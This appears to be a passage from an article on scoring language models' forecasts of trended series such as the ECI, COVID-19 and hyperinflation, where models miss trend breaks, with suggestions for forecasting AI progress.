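Common ways of scoring forecasts can miss this. Suppose two forecasters give the same chance that the ECI will exceed 180, but one puts the 90th percentile at 197 and the other at 240. If the result is 174, they get the same score on the threshold question. The usual penalty for a 90th percentile that turns out too high is a tenth of its distance from the result, so the first forecaster loses 2.3 points and the second 6.6. When Merrill and colleagues scored forecasts about a simulated strategy game by the whole distribution, the correlation with capability was −0.42 at the longest horizon,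 compared with +0.45 on yes-or-no questions about the same games.

Adding a sentence to warn the models that the trend might not continue made no real difference to their forecasts for COVID-19 or hyperinflation. Telling them what the data represented fixed the problem for COVID-19 but had no effect for hyperinflation, although the models could identify the crisis in 46 of 48 cases when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise Brazilian prices, then gave median forecasts about seven million times too high.

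Merrill and colleagues didn't test forecasts of AI progress, and the best models now score well above 155. But a time horizon that doubles every few months is the kind of series that the tested models forecast badly, especially if a limit on compute could end the growth. A forecaster could ask a model to predict the ECI or the number of doublings instead of hours, since both are closer to a straight line. They could also ask for a separate forecast under each scenario and weight the scenarios themselves. Neither approach has a track record yet, so the forecaster should first test it on past series that had breaks.
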